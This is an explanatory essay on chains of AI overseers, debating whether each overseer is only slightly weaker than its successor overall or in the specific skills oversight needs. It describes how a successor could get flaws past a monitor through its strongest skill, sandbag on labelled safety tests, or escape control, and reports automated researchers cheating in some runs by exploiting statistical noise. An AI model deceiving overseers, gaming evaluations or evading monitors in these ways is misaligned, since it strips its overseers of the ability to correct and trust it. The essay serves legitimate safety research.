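# Uneven capability gaps and the premise that each AI overseer is only slightly weaker than its successor

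## How a chain of AI overseers is meant to work

A chain of AI overseers is a proposed way of keeping very capable AI systems under human control. People start with a model they have good reason to trust and use it to help train and check a somewhat stronger one. Once the stronger model has earned trust, it helps them train and check the next, and so on up to systems that no person could supervise alone. At each step, the overseer is the person, model, or combination of the two that does the checking, and the successor is the newer, generally stronger model being checked. The plan depends on each overseer being only slightly weaker than its successor, and the dispute is over how to measure that gap. A successor can be a little better than its overseer overall but much better at one thing, such as deceiving the overseer.

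### Why developers want AI to check AI

The plainer reason for using AI overseers is the volume of work to review. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that human code review had become a bottleneck. A Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it can merge. When Anthropic ran that reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website.

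The deeper reason is that smarter models are harder to oversee. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from an internal Anthropic document, explains this difficulty in terms of ground truth. If a person can read the transcript of what a model did and see whether anything is wrong, the developer has a reliable signal to work from. If the model is smarter than the reader, its actions may be too complex to follow and its faults too subtle to catch, and the developer loses that signal. The essay judged in late 2025 that models had not yet reached this point, because a person could still understand their transcripts, though they were long. A few model releases could overturn that judgement.

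Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim as protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. Laboratories have openly said they want AI to do much of this work. As Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* recounts, OpenAI's Superalignment team announced in 2023 that it would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" (alignment being the work of getting an AI system to do what people intend). The team later collapsed, but the plan survived. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) justified pursuing it on the grounds that safety research will need automation to keep pace as AI begins to build itself.

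### One link of the chain

Suppose people trust model A and have partly trained a stronger model B. A can help them by summarising B's output when there is too much to read, supplying background facts, examining B's internal workings, or solving smaller problems that a person has split off from a larger one. During training, this help shapes the feedback B learns from. Afterwards, A can monitor B in use and flag anything suspicious. People then decide whether B is trustworthy, based partly on A's reports. If it is, B takes A's place and helps them with the next model, C; otherwise, they retrain B or stop.

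Most of the risk comes from that decision to promote B. A mistake there carries up the chain, because an untrustworthy B now supplies the reports people use to judge C. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models the chain mathematically and calls it nested scalable oversight. In the model, the whole chain succeeds only if every step does, so the probabilities multiply. If each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only about 35% of the time.

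The August study shows some of what the work inside one link of the chain involves. Its technical write-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* reports a further run in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 evaluated more than 50 solutions and chose one that used some 2,400 training examples. This closed 65% of the measured gap on an automated audit of the ten failures. The commercial release of Opus 4.8, which went through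 Anthropic's full process, closed 72% of it.

That is an impressive result for one model working on another, but the conditions were favorable. Public benchmarks already existed for all ten failures, so "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked, as Chen and colleagues point out. An overseer further up the chain may have no such benchmark. The automated researchers also needed oversight. According to Diario TI, a later check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 recorded runs, including repeating the same method to take advantage of statistical noise.

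Training a particular model to behave better is also only one part of alignment research. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, calls it direct alignment work and distinguishes it from running experiments and from the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. A chain needs direct work at every link. It also needs a person or model to decide what counts as trustworthy before the promotion decision.

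### Where the idea came from

Most of the method comes from two 2018 proposals. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks "beyond human scale", such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, where one person can neither do the job nor judge how well a machine has done it. It proposes iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard question into smaller ones, gives those to several copies of the current model, and combines the replies. The model then learns to produce the combined answers by itself. With copies of the improved model, the person can produce better answers for the model to learn from, and the cycle repeats.

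Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A hand-written algorithm stood in for the person. The model learned almost as quickly as it did when trained directly on the correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break a problem up, where ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved problems. So the training loop is stable, at least on problems that split neatly. They say the experiments do not show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks in the same way.

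Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed a closer precursor to today's chain. A reward model learns from human feedback to score behaviour, and an agent (an AI system that acts on its environment) trains on those scores. In recursive reward modelling, the agent from step k−1 helps a person evaluate results, and those evaluations are used to train the agent for step k. Their example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Judging the whole book is slow and expensive, so assistant agents help the person score it by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and tracing how the characters develop.

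The scheme depends on an assumption, stated by Leike and colleagues, that evaluating a result is easier than producing it for many tasks. The helper's job must also be simpler and narrower than that of the agent it helps train. They suggest that if both conditions hold and errors stay bounded, one could argue, much as in a proof by induction, that the whole sequence is aligned. The argument would establish that the first agent is aligned, and then that each aligned agent ensures the next one is too. They left open whether errors do stay bounded or whether small mistakes in one agent become larger ones in the next.

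In iterated amplification, the overseer is a person working with several copies of the model, and that team is always "modestly smarter" than the single model learning from it. In the modern chain that Engels and colleagues analyse, trusted models instead oversee slightly stronger ones, so the size of the capability gap now matters in a way that it didn't in 2018.

### The small-gap premise and its two readings

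The small-gap premise is the claim that every AI overseer in the chain is only slightly weaker than its successor. It is appealing because it means no model has to supervise one vastly smarter than itself. A chain with even one large gap does not satisfy the premise.

"Weaker" can be read in two ways. On the overall reading, the gap in overall ability is small, where overall ability is a single score that summarises a model's performance over many tasks. On the skill reading, the gap is small in every task skill that oversight depends on, where a task skill is performance at one task, such as spotting a lie or finding a flaw that somebody has hidden in a computer program.

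A successor that is only slightly stronger than its overseer overall may still be much stronger at a particular skill. Suppose the overall score is the average of twenty tests, each marked out of 100, and the successor's score is five points higher than its overseer's. The successor may have scored five points higher on every test, or it may have scored 100 on one test where the overseer scored 0 and matched the overseer on the other nineteen. If that one test measures deception, the overseer is in a much worse position in the second case.

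The overseer and its successor also don't need the same skills. The overseer has to detect lies, while a hostile successor has to tell them, and a model may be much better at one than the other. Engels and colleagues therefore give each model two scores in every contest, one for playing the overseer (the Guard) and one for playing the model that tries to escape oversight (the Houdini). More precisely, then, the skill reading compares the overseer's ability as a Guard with the successor's ability as a Houdini.

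A model has an uneven profile, often called jagged, when it is far better at some tasks than its overall ability suggests and worse at others. People can be uneven too. An excellent translator, for example, may be very bad at filling in a tax return. Anthropic reports that when Claude Mythos Preview was asked to speed up the code that trains a small AI model in April 2026, it averaged about a 52-fold improvement. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold improvement. But in the same report, Anthropic says that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

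An abrupt ability, often called emergent, is a task skill that is near zero in one model and substantial in the next. Engels and colleagues give the example of a toddler playing chess, who can get much smarter and still win no games. Once the toddler understands the rules, further gains in intelligence start to improve the results. Abrupt abilities may be harder to plan for than an uneven profile, which can build up gradually over several models while developers watch, because they may give developers nothing to observe beforehand.

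### Putting a number on the gap

Elo ratings, which come from chess, are one way to say how large a gap is. Each contestant has a rating, and the difference between two ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. For an overseer facing its successor, the probability p that the overseer wins is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((successor rating − overseer rating) / 400))

The overseer wins half the time when the ratings are equal, 36% of the time when it is 100 points behind, and 9% when it is 400 points behind. Only the difference in ratings matters, so 1,200 against 1,300 gives the same odds as 2,200 against 2,300. The scale follows a chess convention in which a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1.

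Engels and colleagues obtain such ratings for oversight by having models play games against each other. In one game, a model called the Houdini hides a malicious feature in a program, and another called the Guard has to flag it. The researchers record how often each Guard beats each Houdini and fit the ratings that best account for the results.

The formula's accuracy depends on how well the ratings measure skill at the contest in question. Engels and colleagues use ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare the answers of different models, as a stand-in for general ability. A 100-point deficit there means that people would prefer the weaker model's answer about 36% of the time. The chance that the weaker model would catch the stronger one hiding something depends instead on their ratings in the oversight game itself, where the gap may be wider, or the weaker model may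 even have the higher rating if the game favours the guard.

### The objection, step by step

The objection to the small-gap premise runs as follows.

1. Developers can keep each step of the chain small in overall ability, but how small the steps really are depends on the measure, and the gaps in single skills may be much larger. (See "How large the gap between successive models is, overall and by skill".)
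2. Oversight succeeds or fails at particular tasks. A small overall gap therefore does not guarantee that the overseer will win the contest that matters. (See "What a small overall gap implies for a single oversight task".)
3. Some skills may arrive abruptly. In that case developers cannot measure the dangerous gap in advance and shorten the step to suit. (See "Whether new abilities arrive abruptly and can be foreseen".)
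4. Deception may be a skill in which successors pull ahead. If it improves faster than detection, an untrustworthy successor can pass its overseer's checks. (See "Whether deception improves faster than detection".)
5. Oversight can also fail without any deception. If the successor works in a field that the overseer does not know, the overseer may approve bad work because it cannot tell it from good. (See "Whether an overseer can judge work in fields it does not know".)
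6. A successor that passes when it should have failed becomes the next overseer. One large gap, in one skill, at one link, can therefore undo a chain in which every overall step was small. (See "What the evidence supports and what would settle the dispute".)

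## The case that small steps keep each overseer competent

Defenders of the chain can answer this objection by arguing that developers control the size of each step, so no overseer ever falls far behind its successor. Alternatively, they can accept that a successor will be well ahead in some areas and argue that developers can strengthen the overseer there. People often combine these arguments, but small steps help only if the skills that matter for oversight improve roughly in line with overall ability. Strengthening the overseer can work even when those skills improve unevenly, provided developers know which ones to strengthen.

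### No system has to align a much smarter one

The fullest defence of small steps is *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a post from September 2025. It replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. The post's author reads their case as resting mainly on a jump in an AI's intelligence and options. Developers train the AI on tasks they can grade, in settings where it can't do much harm. Later the AI is far more intelligent and has options it never had in training, such as seizing control of an army, and nobody can predict what it will do with them.

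The post's author thinks developers can avoid that jump. They would first build AI agents at about human level that they have good reason to trust. Those agents would build a slightly more capable successor, which would build another, and so on. "No system needs to align an AI system that is vastly smarter than itself," the author writes, so the problem doesn't obviously get much harder from one generation to the next.

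In a second version of the story, the first agents only have to follow instructions reliably on hard research tasks, such as machine-learning problems that would take a human expert 12 months. They don't have to be good enough to trust with unlimited power. Developers ask them to build a system that people can trust with 24-month problems, then ask that system to build one that people can trust with work in other fields, such as diplomacy. The author calls this a "basin of instruction following", meaning that an AI that follows instructions fairly well will help to build one that follows them better. The author acknowledges that building a trustworthy 24-month agent must itself be a 12-month task. If it took 18 months of work, the 12-month agents couldn't do it and the chain would stall.

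One objection is that many small jumps still add up to one enormous jump. The author replies that the labour that goes into oversight grows along with capability. As AI systems do more work, that work becomes harder for people to evaluate, but the systems also put more work into evaluating it. The author credits this point to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) objects to treating the whole path from human-level AI to superintelligence as a single leap. He argues that if developers get one generation right, they can direct its efforts towards getting the next one right, and no generation has to work out the entire route.

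Carlsmith also shares Anthropic's worry that safety research will fall behind without automation. In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he imagines huge numbers of very capable AIs advancing capabilities while safety research depends on a small number of slow humans.

This is a good argument about the volume of work. If a successor writes a million lines of code a day, a larger workforce of overseers can read them. The argument also addresses the worry about a small overall gap repeated many times. It is much weaker when capabilities are uneven, because the successor may be ahead in a skill that none of the overseers has, and adding more of them doesn't supply that skill. It also gives no particular reason to think overseers could handle an ability that appears abruptly.

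One reader of the post objected that the scheme depends on a sharp overseer, which developers don't have. Another asked how anyone would judge whether an AI's changes to another AI had made it more obedient or had helped it escape further oversight. The author replied that if superintelligences were building Dyson spheres (vast structures around a star that collect its energy) in 2035, people would have no idea how to check the work, but they wouldn't need to, because a slightly weaker superintelligence would check it. That overseer would have to be aligned, which would depend on the one before it, and so on back to the first system, which people themselves would have had to align.

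That reply depends heavily on the first link, as the author accepts. The author thinks the first system doesn't need to be much smarter than people, or to do much more work than they can evaluate. Agents able to do year-long research tasks would be enough, perhaps with thousands of them working together. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree. They hold that an AI able to solve the alignment problem would have to exceed humanity's geniuses, and that nobody should trust such an AI before solving the problem. The Dyson sphere reply also assumes at every later link that "slightly weaker" means strong enough to check the work. This restates the small-gap premise without giving a reason to believe the skill reading of it.

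### Setting values before the successor pulls ahead

A second small-step argument comes from a commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic essay on losing ground truth. Suppose model N is aligned and developers are training model N+1. N+1 can do almost nothing at first and overtakes N only near the end of training, so the overseer is the smarter of the two for most of the run. During that time, N can help people instil good values in N+1, and then help keep those values in place as training continues. Once N+1 is finished, it does the same for N+2.

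The commenter compares this to a proof by induction, as Leike and colleagues had done for recursive reward modelling. The base case is Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024 that the commenter considers aligned. The inductive step is the claim that an aligned model N can reliably produce an aligned model N+1.

The argument cleverly makes the gap at the end of training less important. Unlike the argument from labour, it also offers some protection against an ability that appears abruptly. If a talent for deception appears late in the run, the model already has good values and so is not inclined to deceive its overseer. That protection lasts only as long as the values do, and the commenter says the whole view depends on the values of N+1 not drifting arbitrarily far from those of N. The argument also doesn't fully deal with uneven capabilities. A half-trained model can be well behind its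 overseer overall but already ahead at one skill, so the safe part of training may be shorter for some skills than for others.

The commenter cites an experiment in "sandwiching" as evidence that the inductive step works. In sandwiching, people who know less than a model about a subject try to get reliable work out of it, and experts check the results. The experiment appears to be the one in Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People answered difficult questions with help from an unreliable chatbot and did better than either the chatbot alone or people without it. The commenter says this worked wonderfully, but Anthropic called the results an "encouraging sign" that researchers could study scalable oversight with the models of the day. The experiment supports the idea that a weaker party can get good answers out of a stronger one. It doesn't test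 the induction, because no model went on to oversee a stronger one and the chatbot, though it made mistakes, wasn't trying to fool anyone.

Evan Hubinger, who wrote the essay, replied that he agreed this is the main plan and thought it had a reasonable chance of working. He doubted that the gaps between models would stay small, and said Anthropic still relied extensively on direct human review to catch alignment problems.

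### What smooth progress guarantees

Both arguments hold only if developers can keep each step of progress small. In Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explicitly make a similar assumption, which they call approximate continuity. They assume that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data, without large jumps.

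They make no such assumption about the calendar. If AI systems take over AI research, progress could speed up enormously and the assumption would still hold, because research effort would have gone up too. This suits the defenders of the chain quite well. A developer who wants a smaller step can add less computing power before stopping to check the result, however fast the field is moving. (Whether a larger number of smaller steps makes the whole chain safer is a separate calculation, since each extra link is another chance to fail.)

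Shah and colleagues' evidence is strongest for overall ability. They argue from history that big jumps are rare in fields where many people are working hard to improve the same thing, because a breakthrough on one part of the problem leaves the other parts limiting progress. They also cite several attempts to predict the scores of large models from those of smaller ones. Owen found that scores on broad benchmarks could be predicted to within 20 percentage points when computing power increased tenfold. Gadre and colleagues predicted average error over 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power of the model they were predicting. An error of up to 20 points is large for a forecast used to choose a safe step, but these results suggest that overall ability seldom jumps without warning.

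Shah and colleagues don't claim that every skill is so well behaved. They can tolerate a sudden improvement on three conditions:

- It isn't too large, so the model doesn't go from incapable of a task to reliably good at it in one jump.
- Such surprises are rare enough for developers to deal with each one at reasonable expense.
- It isn't too general, so only a narrow capability improves.

They found that most reported jumps on single tasks were under 50 percentage points, and that only a few went from chance to above 90%. These included GPT-3's jump on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4's on a task that its designers had chosen because language models did poorly on it. Both jumps followed a roughly tenfold or greater increase in computing power.

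The condition about narrow capabilities is the small-step camp's best answer to an uneven profile. Shah and colleagues argue that if a model improves sharply at one skill, its other skills will probably hold it back in real tasks. A model that suddenly writes brilliant exploits still has to choose a target, avoid detection and carry out a long plan. This argument is more reassuring about a model causing a disaster by itself than about one link in a chain of overseers, where getting a hidden flaw past one overseer may take only one skill. The model doesn't have to do this reliably either. A successor could go from never fooling its overseer to fooling it half the time and still satisfy the condition on size, but its overseer would then be no better than chance at catching the flaws.

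### Giving the overseer more copies and more time

The second argument grants that the overseer may be less capable than the AI it oversees. Carlsmith suggests starting with a trusted AI that is only slightly less capable than the new one, then compensating for the remaining gap. It helps that judging a piece of work is often easier than producing it. Developers can also amplify the overseer by running many copies of it, letting it work for a long time, or breaking the evaluation into chunks.

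The September 2025 post applies this to its own example. A sceptic might ask how an agent that can manage only 12-month tasks could train one that does 24-month tasks. One answer in the post is to run many 12-month agents to score a single 24-month agent. The post doesn't spell out the procedure, but it would presumably go something like this:

1. The 24-month agent finishes a project and hands over its code, data and reasoning.
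2. The overseers split the review into jobs that each take 12 months or less. One reruns the main experiment, another checks whether the data support the conclusions, and others look for tampering.
3. They combine their findings into a score.
4. Developers train the 24-month agent on that score.

This works if the review splits cleanly and the reviewers have different blind spots. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of spotting a hidden flaw and their mistakes are independent, ten reviewers would all miss it only about 3% of the time. Ten copies of the same model are unlikely to be independent, and they will all miss a flaw that falls into a blind spot they share. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes the related argument that, in automated safety research, even correct results can add up to an overconfident assessment, for example if whoever combines them misjudges how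 closely their uncertainties are correlated.

Carlsmith has doubts about how far amplification can go. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he finds it hard to see how these techniques would help average M-Turkers, who do small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website, to evaluate new research in string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, he points out that a chain requires less. The question is then whether a giant team of average M-Turkers could train a slightly smarter M-Turker well enough to trust, whether a team of those could train a smarter one still, and so on up to one who can judge string theory. He leaves this question open. It tests the chain more fairly than the original example, but it again assumes that the M-Turkers get smarter by small steps in physics as well as in general.

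A commenter on an earlier Carlsmith essay, *How might we solve the alignment problem?*, suggests as a rule of thumb that a less intelligent agent can still make a discovery, but its chance of doing so within a given time falls exponentially as its intelligence decreases. Suppose the chance of finding a flaw in any given hour halves with each step down in ability. An overseer one step behind would need only about twice as long as an equal, but an overseer ten steps behind would need about a thousand times as long. The commenter concludes that oversight can work if the gain in capability is small enough or there is enough trusted AI labour, and that in reality it will probably need both.

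Running more copies of an overseer and giving it more time work well for closing a small capability gap, and developers can use both on a particular weak skill if the overseer already has some of it. Neither helps much when the skill is near zero. A toddler who doesn't know the rules of chess won't find the winning move by thinking longer or by working with other toddlers who don't know them either. An overseer may be in the same position if its successor gains an ability abruptly.

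### Keeping the answers from the successor

The post's other suggestion is to give the overseer information that the successor doesn't have. Agents that do 12-month tasks could search historical records for forecasting questions too hard for them to normally answer, and note what happened. They would then give the 24-month agent the questions without the outcomes, compare its forecasts with the record, and train it on the result. Because the overseer knows the outcomes, it can grade an agent that is better at forecasting than it is.

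Where this method applies, it doesn't matter how far ahead the successor is, or whether its skill developed gradually or suddenly. In Chen and colleagues' study, public benchmarks served much the same purpose by establishing whether each fix had worked.

The method applies only where somebody already has the answer and the successor does not. A model that read about an election during training can't make an honest forecast of the result. Many of the most important judgements in a chain have no known answer, including whether a new safety method will still work on a stronger model. The method also trains a skill more than it establishes trust. An untrustworthy successor could forecast as well as it can when it suspects that its overseer knows the outcome, and behave differently when nobody does. The case for the method therefore depends on good behaviour carrying over from questions with known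 answers to questions without them. The post's author expects it to carry over at least to similar tasks, because a model that has learned to follow instructions on one set of year-long research problems has no obvious reason to stop on a similar set. The author allows that some models may scheme by default, in which case that expectation fails.

### Training an overseer for the job

Developers could train an overseer specifically for oversight instead of using the previous general-purpose model. Its capabilities would also be uneven, but deliberately so, with more strength in the skills that oversight needs. The research organisation Transluce announced a plan of this kind in July 2026. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) wants an assistant that could answer questions such as whether a model has an objective it wouldn't admit to, or in which situations it sandbags (deliberately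 performs below its ability).

The method turns each question into a short computer program that runs an experiment on the model under study. The program might change the model's input, alter its internal activity or train it further, and then measure what happens. To test for sandbagging, for example, a program has one AI model write a batch of tasks, 20 by default. It then runs the model under study on each task twice, once as written and once labelled as a safety evaluation. Another model rates the technical skill of every reply from 0 to 10. If the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the label, the program reports a gap. The overseer's job is to find the kinds of task that produce a gap.

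Steinhardt would train such an overseer in stages:

1. It studies a large and varied collection of these programs together with their outputs, and learns to predict some of the outputs from the others. In this way it builds up detailed knowledge of one particular model.
2. It practises harder oversight tasks by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, with rewards that a program can verify.
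3. It learns to take a question in ordinary language, write a suitable program and produce data that fits, which a person can check by running the code.

This proposal is attractive because running a program gives its true output, so in Steinhardt's words the training data "can never be 'wrong'". A weaker model can learn from that data about a stronger one without understanding its work. Because the overseer learns from experiments on the particular model it will oversee, it could in principle learn where that model is unusually strong. Of all the proposals, this one most directly addresses uneven capabilities. It could also help with an ability that appears abruptly, once the ability exists and somebody thinks to write a program that tests for it.

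The output of a program is true only as a record of what the program did. If the judge inside it can't tell skilled work from unskilled work in some field, the program will accurately record a bad judgement. The programs also have to be built around the right question. The sandbagging check compares a model's performance on a task that carries a label with its performance on the same task without one, so a model that recognises both as tests can underperform on both, and the check will find no gap. Steinhardt's working thesis is that programs like these can express any well-defined question about oversight. That may be right, but somebody still has to think of the question. Steinhardt has published a staged plan for testing the thesis, so the case for this kind of overseer rests on the design and not yet on results.

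### Knowing everything the successor knows

Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2018 paper on iterated amplification, sets a stricter requirement in his writing on universality. The overseer must know whatever the overseen model knows, on every topic. A rough test is to imagine asking both the same question. If the overseer meets the requirement, a person who has heard its answer never has a reason to change their mind after hearing the model's. The model may still be faster, or able to produce things the overseer couldn't, as long as it knows nothing relevant that the overseer doesn't.

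Christiano concedes much of the objection by including the words "on every topic". A small gap in overall ability is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet his standard. An overseer could know more than its successor on average and still fail because it doesn't know a single fact, such as that the code it has just approved contains a back door. A much weaker overseer could meet the standard if it had a good enough way of finding out what the successor knows.

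Google DeepMind's plan contains a closely related idea, which Shah and colleagues call informed oversight. People could rule out misalignment if they knew everything that the AI "knew" when it produced its outputs, and always correctly endorsed those outputs. Because that is a great deal to ask, Shah and colleagues aim only for this: a person's verdict on each output should be as good as if that person understood all of the AI's reasons for producing it and had unlimited time to reflect. They give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Its moves may be excellent for reasons that a human observer can't see.

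Their main suggestion for uncovering those reasons is debate, in which two copies of the same model compete to point out flaws in each other's output and a human judges. Suppose an AI has drafted a legal contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would take a very long time to check it, but a second AI can search it for flaws and point to a few suspicious lines, which a person can judge quickly.

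Debate handles uneven capabilities and sudden gains in a way that a weaker overseer can't, because if the critic is a copy of the successor, it has every skill the successor has gained. But developers have less reason to trust this critic, since it is the same model they are unsure about. Shah and colleagues warn that an AI monitor may itself be misaligned and choose not to report what it sees. They also note that debate works only if refuting a lie is easier than getting away with one, which researchers are still trying to establish. Experimental results so far are mixed. According to their review, Kenton and colleagues found that when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not significantly outperform asking the weaker judge the question directly.

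A model may also have knowledge it can't put into words. It might choose an action because of a statistical pattern in a huge body of data, or because of a concept that has no short description in any human language. Shah and colleagues think oversight methods need to account for such reasons too, even if nobody can make them explicit. An overseer that learns about its successor only through explanations would miss them, and so would not meet Christiano's requirement even if the successor were perfectly honest.

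## The case that a successor can be far ahead where it matters

An overseer that lacks even one fact can fail Christiano's requirement. Critics of the small-gap premise expect a chain of overseers to fail in similarly narrow ways, even when each successor is only slightly more capable overall. In their view, the successor may be far ahead in one skill that developers could have measured. It may also gain an ability abruptly, leaving developers nothing to measure beforehand. Or the overseer may be good at building AI systems but poor at judging whether they are trustworthy.

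### The largest gap and the average gap

An average can hide the one gap that a hostile successor would use. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose that ten skills bear on oversight and that the successor starts level with its overseer on all of them. Further training adds 50 Elo points to nine of the skills and 450 to the tenth, for an average gain of 90. If the gap were a uniform 90 points, the overseer would win any contest 37% of the time. With the uneven gains, its chance depends on which skill the contest turns on, and so on who gets to choose:

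| Gap | Who chooses the skill | Overseer's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 90 points | Makes no difference | 37% |
| Uneven | Nobody (random draw) | 39% |
| Uneven | The overseer | 43% |
| Uneven | The successor | 7% |

Unevenness does no harm by itself. If the skill tested in each contest is chosen at random, the overseer does slightly better than it would against a successor that had improved evenly, because nine times in ten the gap is only 50 points. But on these numbers, the overseer does worse than under the uniform gap if contests land on the successor's best skill more than about 15% of the time, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

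A successor that works against oversight needs only one way past the overseer, so it would use the skill in which it is furthest ahead. An honest successor has no reason to concentrate its mistakes there, so the average gap across skills is a reasonably good guide to the overseer's chance of catching them.

A successor can learn to exploit its overseer's weaknesses without intending to. If developers train it on the overseer's approval, training will strengthen whatever wins approval, including tricks that work only because the overseer is bad at spotting them. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that today's methods already produce models that pursue high scores, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly.

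The largest gap matters only if the skill is relevant and is enough on its own to get past the overseer. A 450-point lead in translating poetry is probably harmless. If the successor must also win on one of its ordinary skills, the overseer's chance of stopping it rises from 7% to about 47%, or to about 70% if it must also win on two, assuming the contests are independent.

Real training could easily produce a lopsided capability profile, because a model gets far more practice at tasks a computer can set and mark than at anything else. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from November, Christiano says he thinks even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could have a profile that left humans very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. His claim is about humans, though, and an AI overseer trained in the same data centre would presumably share much of that profile.

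### When ability generalises and good behaviour does not

Yudkowsky and Soares worry about something more drastic than one strong skill. They argue that an AI's capabilities may suddenly generalise, meaning that they carry over to many new fields at once, while its alignment stays behind. Soares named this the "sharp left turn" in 2022. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Many hard tasks draw on the same underlying skills, such as modelling the world, making plans and getting round obstacles. A system that acquires these in a general form gets better in many fields together, including some it never trained in.
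2. The world corrects mistakes of ability. An engineer with false beliefs about steel builds bridges that fall down, and can learn from it.
3. The world doesn't correct goals in the same way. An AI that wants the wrong thing can still build excellent bridges.
4. Ability therefore spreads to new situations, and the good behaviour that developers trained into the system in the old ones may not.

Their usual analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants. Human intelligence proved useful for spaceflight, which no ancestor had practised, but the drive to leave descendants generalised much less well, and people invented contraception.

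If this is right, it undermines the proposal that developers instil good values in model N+1 while model N is still ahead of it, because those values might not survive a sharp left turn. The small-gap premise would also be false on both readings. An abrupt gain in one skill can leave the overall score almost unchanged, but a sudden gain in general ability makes the overall gap large as well, and developers who had added only a little computing power would not have expected it.

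The weak point is the analogy between humans and AI, which the AI researcher Quintin Pope disputes. For most of human history, he argues, nearly everything a person learned died with them. Knowledge piled up very quickly once people could pass it on through language and culture. AI training already preserves learning from one step to the next, so a new model can't make a similar leap by starting to preserve it.

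Even if the evolutionary story is wrong, some skills may arrive abruptly. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven math problems that each carry a million-dollar reward) in 2026. That is very fast progress, but it took about three years and many models, so it doesn't establish a large jump between one model and the next.

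### A model that can build its successor but not align it

The alignment researcher Leo Gao thinks the weak point is the overseer. He usually expects AI to need 5 to 15 years and at least one major breakthrough to match the best human experts. But he starts from a faster scenario, which he thinks is unlikely but worth taking seriously, in which today's models get there in two to four years with only more computing power and minor improvements. The first AI in the chain would then look much like current models. Gao thinks these are mostly aligned and certainly aren't plotting against anyone, so he is fairly relaxed about the first AI.

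Gao also doubts that a sharp left turn, a dangerous jump in generality, would spoil it. If current models are nearly able to start building their own successors, the jump would have to come at almost exactly the same time as that ability. He calls this a strong claim and says the explanations he can think of for it feel as though he started from the conclusion.

He argues that at some later link in the chain, a model will know how to build its successor but not how to align it, because progress in capability is easier to verify than progress in alignment. People could test whether an AI is superintelligent by asking it to make a trillion dollars. Even if it cheated by hacking the bank, cheating on that scale would take enormous ability. Testing whether the AI is aligned is harder because people have to tell a trustworthy system from one that is acting trustworthy, and this becomes more difficult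 as the AI gets better at acting.

People and AI systems both tend to improve fastest at work they can check. So a typical model in the chain will probably be better at building than at judging, and will be promoted for how well it builds. *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast published in 2025, gives an example. A model called Agent-3 makes a real attempt to align its successor, Agent-4, and fails partly because it can't tell success from failure.

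The overseer could pass on bad values without noticing even if it matched the successor in every skill and the successor wasn't hostile when training began. Narrowing the capability gap between the two models would therefore help much less against this failure than against an uneven successor.

Gao concedes that capability isn't perfectly measurable either, since developers train to the benchmarks and a model that passes every PhD-level test still isn't equivalent to a PhD. He concludes that capability is clearly easier to verify than alignment in the limit, but not necessarily at the margin. This matters because a chain of overseers advances in marginal steps. A developer choosing between two similar models may find it nearly as hard to tell which is more capable as to tell which is better aligned. The argument works only if this difference in ease of verification becomes large at some link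 in the chain. Gao gives a reason to expect that it will, but no reason to expect it early.

Gao points out that the obvious remedy, spending more computing power on alignment than on capability, achieves little if nobody can recognise good alignment research. He prefers to look for something stricter than alignment that is easier to check, such as a simulation of a group of thoughtful people who work on the problem for a very long time. The overseer would have to verify that the simulation was accurate, which Gao considers difficult but perhaps possible. A commenter replied that nobody is on course to simulate people within two to four years. The commenter also thought that aligning an AI involves hard philosophical problems, and that nobody knows how to verify philosophy either.

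### Whether the overseer becomes capable too late

Another response to Gao is to keep improving the overseer until it is good at alignment as well. The AI safety writer Joe Rogero thinks the overseer would be too dangerous to use by then. He suspects that any AI smart enough to solve alignment is also smart enough to escape human control, or at least to design a successor that can.

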